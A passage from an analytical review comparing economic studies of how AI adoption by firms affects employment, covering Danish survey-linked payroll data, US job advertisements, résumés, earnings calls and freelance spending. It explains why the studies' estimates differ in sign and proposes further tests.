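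The gap arose because adopters hired fewer people, and departures did not increase. The number of staff with under two years at the firm fell about 24 percent below trend. In occupations with high AI exposure scores, employment at adopters was 25 percent below trend, compared with 7 percent in other occupations. Wages did not change. Among the smaller firms, the fastest-growing adopters grew as fast as the fastest-growing non-adopters, but the shortfall appeared at firms with median growth or less.

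Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, because a firm's AI use and its hiring probably both follow from its overall strategy. The extended trend could also produce a gap even if AI had no effect. If adopters grew 3 or 4 percentage points a year faster than their normal rate in 2021 and 2022, and non-adopters did not, extending that growth forward would open a gap of 6 to 8 percent after two years and roughly 9 to 11 percent by late 2025. Adopters and non-adopters follow their trends almost identically before 2023, but this is weak reassurance because the economists fitted the trends to those same months.

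Raymond and Dillon found a similar pattern among firms that bought GitHub Copilot, which hired heavily in 2021 and early 2022 and then slowed their hiring. But a temporary boom could explain the Danish result only if it were stronger at small adopters than at other firms in the same industry, and stronger in exposed occupations than in others. That is possible, but it makes the boom a less convincing explanation for the whole gap.

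The gap has not shown up clearly in Denmark's total employment. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of Denmark's central bank, takes this to mean that people who might have joined firms that adopted AI found jobs elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026).

Another Danish study, summarised in Rockwool Foundation Berlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to official records up to December 2024. It found no change in earnings or hours, either for workers who used chatbots or at firms that adopted them. This may be compatible with the central bank study, since a firm can hire fewer people without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff. The worker study also ends a year earlier, when the gap in the central bank study was about half its later size.

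### Advertisements for people to install AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses the same workforce data as the Ramp study. Its May 2026 version covers 281,111 US firms. A firm counts as an adopter once it advertises for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into the firm's work.

One study searched 198.8 million job advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering" and found about 603,000 matches. A language model then identified 131,845 of these as advertisements for jobs integrating generative AI. The 10,433 firms that posted them, 3.7 percent of the sample, were counted as adopters. Adopters averaged 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms.

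From early 2023, employment of junior workers (the group Kharazian and colleagues call entry-level) fell at the adopters relative to other firms, by about 9 percent after six quarters. Senior employment kept rising, as it had for years.

Most of the fall came from hiring. Adopters hired about 4.0 fewer junior workers per quarter than the comparison predicted, while junior departures fell by only 1.1. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in hiring as about 80 percent, but they divide the drop by the average for all firms, 5.06 junior hires per quarter. Adopters are much larger and averaged about 30 hires per quarter, roughly half of them junior, so their drop is closer to 27 percent (4 / 15).

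The main comparison counts a firm as an adopter for the whole period if it ever posts an integrator job. About 30 firms a month posted their first one before 2023, so only about 5 percent of adopters had posted one when junior employment began to fall at the start of 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. Something else, such as higher interest rates, could also have caused the fall, although adopters had not cut staff more than other firms after earlier surprise rate rises.

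A second comparison avoids this problem by measuring time from each firm's first integrator advertisement, using the Callaway–Sant'Anna method. Junior employment starts to fall about two quarters after the advertisement and is 8 percent lower after eight quarters, with no significant differences in the two years before it. This estimate is the better one to compare with the Ramp–Revelio estimate.

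Job advertisements miss firms that buy AI tools without creating a job to manage them, and they can date adoption too late for firms that bought the tools before advertising. An advertisement also shows that a firm plans to reorganise its work, which a $100 subscription does not. The 8 percent fall therefore reflects deliberate changes at larger firms, and it may be a poor guide to what happens at a 20-person firm that buys chat subscriptions.

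### AI work described on résumés

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues also used Revelio data from 2010 to 2023 in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025). They looked for employees whose résumés describe developing AI applications, used language models to extract what each application did, and compared these descriptions with the tasks in each occupation. The measure comes from résumés, although Kharazian and colleagues describe it as based on patents.

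The method shows which jobs a particular firm's AI could affect. If a bank builds a system that checks loan documents, its loan clerks get a high score, while clerks at a bank without such a system do not.

To separate the effect of AI from firms' own growth plans, the economists used the universities where each firm had traditionally recruited. In their example, State Street hires more from Boston University and BNY Mellon more from Wharton. If Boston University starts producing more AI graduates than Wharton, adopting AI becomes cheaper for State Street, regardless of its growth plans. Firms that adopted more AI for this reason had faster growth in revenue, profits, productivity and employment.

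Inside those firms, when an occupation's average exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, its share of the firm's staff fell by about 14.5 percent over five years. The decline was smaller if the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could spend the saved time on the rest of their job. Overall, employment in the best-paid, most exposed jobs fell by about 3.1 percent relative to the least exposed jobs in the same firm, but faster growth at AI-using firms slightly more than offset this.

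This is the best evidence that a firm can grow because of AI while some of its occupations shrink. It supports the direction of the Ramp–Revelio result more than its size, because the data mostly predate generative AI, and a machine-learning team at a large bank is very different from a coding agent at a start-up. Résumés also miss firms that buy AI from outside, which Ramp's records capture.

The university comparison has a weakness too. Universities that train more AI specialists may also produce better graduates in other fields or be in fast-growing regions. The firms that usually hire their graduates might then have grown anyway.

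### Earnings calls and company accounts

In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) used a language model to search what executives of listed companies told investors each quarter for statements that the company was using or investing in AI. They counted a company as an adopter after two consecutive quarters with such statements. They then matched 1,296 adopters to similar companies in the same sector that never adopted.

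After ChatGPT's release, employment at the adopters grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than at the matched companies. In the years before, the estimated gap was 0.3 points in the same direction and not significant. Rice and Guerrini contrast the two periods, but the difference between the estimates is well within the margin of error, so their data don't show that ChatGPT changed the relationship between AI and employment.

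Earnings calls also reflect what executives want investors to hear. A company about to cut jobs for other reasons may start talking about AI to make the cuts sound like progress. Rice and Guerrini acknowledge that they cannot rule out restructuring plans that coincide with the AI announcements.

In a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues combined a survey with the accounts of more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. They used the adoption rates of similar American firms to isolate the effect of AI on European firms. AI raised output per worker by 4 percent, and they found no adverse effect on employment.

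However, annual accounts may be too coarse to detect a modest effect on employment. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis with annual accounts for the same Danish firms, the margin of error ran from about −8 to +5 percent, which includes no effect and most of the effects they found with monthly wages.

### Less freelance work, more employees

Stevens's *Payrolls to Prompts* used only Ramp's payment data to follow firms that had paid freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in both of the first two quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. More than half of the firms that paid these marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 paid them nothing in the second quarter of 2025.

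He sorted the firms by the share of their spending that went to freelancers in the second quarter of 2022. By the third quarter of 2025, the group that had relied on freelancers most had cut that share by 15 percentage points relative to the group that had relied on them least. Its share of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic had risen by 0.8 points more.

From these changes Stevens estimates that firms spent 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance work. The rounded figures imply about 5 cents (0.8 / 15 = 0.053), as does the low end of his claim that AI is 20 to 25 times cheaper. For the next group down he estimates 30 cents, though that figure is significant only in the final quarter. The increase in AI spending per dollar cut from freelance work is therefore very uncertain, but all these figures are well below a dollar.

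The firms that relied most on freelancers would probably have cut back somewhat even without AI. Many must have been in the middle of a large project in spring 2022 and needed fewer freelancers once it ended. Stevens also notes that this group was already spending unusually large amounts on freelancers in late 2021. If part of the cut had nothing to do with AI, the 3 cents is not the price of replacing a dollar of human work.

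Headcount can rise at the same firms. Suppose Alder, the online retailer, stops paying freelancers $4,000 a month to write product descriptions and spends $120 a month on AI instead, or 3 cents for each dollar cut. It saves $3,880 a month, or about $46,600 a year, which is enough to cover much or all of the cost of another customer service agent. If Alder hires one, its headcount rises even though the freelancers have lost their work.

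Replacing freelance marketplaces with AI can account for only a small part of firms' AI spending. Among Ramp's customers in the study, the share of spending going to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. The rise was more than five times the fall. The rest of the AI spending may have replaced other work or paid for things that firms had not done before.

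*Payrolls to Prompts* allows that overall demand for workers could rise, for example if firms need more people to run AI systems than the systems replace. Kharazian and colleagues have records of both freelance spending and employment, so they could check whether firms that cut freelance spending also added employees.

### Why the results have different signs

The table compares the Ramp–Revelio estimates with the studies that measured employment after firms adopted AI.

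| Study | Evidence of AI use | Comparison | Employment result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharazian and colleagues | At least $100 of AI payments a month for three months | Firms that adopt later | +10.2% at high-intensity adopters, −0.6% at low-intensity adopters, averaged over two years |
| Bonin and colleagues | Answer to an official survey | Own past trend, relative to non-users | −6% after two years |
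| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertisement for an AI integrator | Firms without such advertisements | −8% for junior staff after two years |
| Hampole and colleagues | AI work described on résumés | Firms with different university ties | Growth at adopters, decline in exposed jobs |
| Rice and Guerrini | Statements in two earnings calls in a row | Matched companies that never adopt | Growth 0.7 points a year slower since ChatGPT |

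The results conflict less when the figures cover the same period. The Danish gap grew roughly steadily to 6 percent, so it averaged about 3 percent over the two years. The Ramp–Revelio estimate for low-intensity adopters has a 95 percent interval from −3.7 to 2.6 percent, which just includes a 3 percent fall. The 8 percent fall in junior staff also averages about 3 percent over two years, which is within the interval of about −5 to 2 percent for entry-level headcount at low-intensity adopters.

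The disagreement is therefore about high-intensity adopters, the firms that spend heavily on AI per employee. Survey answers and advertisements don't distinguish them from firms that spend little, so if they are a minority, a gain among them might not show up in the average.

The year of adoption is a poor explanation for why the estimates have opposite signs. Firms that adopted in 2023 had weaker tools than those that adopted in 2025, so they might have gained less. But the largest Ramp–Revelio estimate, 57 percent at month 24, comes only from firms that adopted by November 2023. That estimate is imprecise, but it doesn't suggest that early adopters did badly.

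Hosseini and Lichtinger found reduced hiring in the United States too, but the many differences between Denmark and the United States could affect the size of the result.

Firm size makes the disagreement harder to explain, because small firms fell behind in Denmark while the high-intensity firms that grew in the Ramp data averaged only 27 employees. Funding and ambition to grow are more promising explanations. About a third of the Ramp–Revelio adopters had venture capital, and such firms may use AI to expand, whereas a firm with steady sales would use it to avoid replacing people who leave. The Danish figures are consistent with this explanation, since the fastest-growing adopters did not fall behind.

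Profile data miss some departures that appear in wage records, so headcount at adopters would look too high if adopters had more of these missed departures. But profile data can reveal a fall in hiring, since Hosseini and Lichtinger found fewer junior workers in the same data. To catch late updates, they downloaded the job histories again in April 2026, more than a year after their sample ends, while Kharazian and colleagues allowed only four months for such updates.

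Whether a study compares an AI-using firm with other firms or with its own past can reverse the sign of the estimated employment effect, even when every headcount is correct. The next table shows two invented firms that each had 100 employees at the end of 2022, when one of them adopted AI.

| | Adopter | Other firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in 2021 and 2022 | 12% | 3% |
| Yearly growth in 2023 and 2024 | 8% | 3% |
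| Employees at the end of 2024 | 117 | 106 |
| Employees if the earlier growth had continued | 125 | 106 |

The adopter ends up 10 percent larger than the other firm but 7 percent below its own trend. A researcher who compares the two firms' growth reports a gain but ignores the adopter's head start. A researcher who uses the Danish method reports a loss because they assume that 12 percent growth would have lasted.

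Kharazian and colleagues chose later adopters to avoid such head starts. Both methods would produce the same result if the two groups had grown at the same rate beforehand, but the high-intensity group's three pre-period flags are some reason to doubt that they did.

Differences in firm type and in the comparison used seem the most likely reasons for the opposite signs, and the mixing of heavy and light users is nearly as likely. No single study can establish the reason, because each differs from the others in several ways at once.

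### Swapping definitions between datasets

The easiest test would be to apply the job-advertisement definition of adoption to the Ramp–Revelio firms. Revelio sells data on job advertisements as well as worker profiles, so Kharazian and colleagues could find out which of their 21,559 firms had advertised for an AI integrator. They could then estimate how entry-level headcount changed at the same firms after their first AI payments and after their first such advertisement. If headcount rose after the payments but fell after the advertisements, the definition of adoption would explain much of the disagreement. If it rose after both, the type of firm would be a better explanation.

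They could also try the Danish method, fitting a trend to each firm's earlier headcount and checking whether high-intensity adopters rose above it. Revelio's job histories make this possible because they go back years before most firms joined Ramp. A gain above that trend would be much harder to dismiss as growth already under way. They would need to try several starting years, since a trend fitted only to the hiring boom of 2021 would have the same weakness as the Danish study.

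Bonin and colleagues could run the opposite test by using later adopters as controls. AI use among the firms in their survey rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025, so the survey includes many later adopters. The growth through 2024 of firms that first reported AI in 2025 could indicate how the 2023 adopters might have grown without it. This would also help as ordinary firms that don't use AI become scarcer. By September 2026, 59 percent of Danish firms used it, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026).

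The payment-based definition of AI adoption is harder to apply to other datasets. Hosseini and Lichtinger have no payment data for their 281,111 firms, and a Danish version would need records from a bank or payment company. Testing whether the country affects the results would require a US study that links survey answers to payroll records, as the Danish one does. The Census Bureau is well placed to do this because it already asks US firms about AI and has employment records for them.
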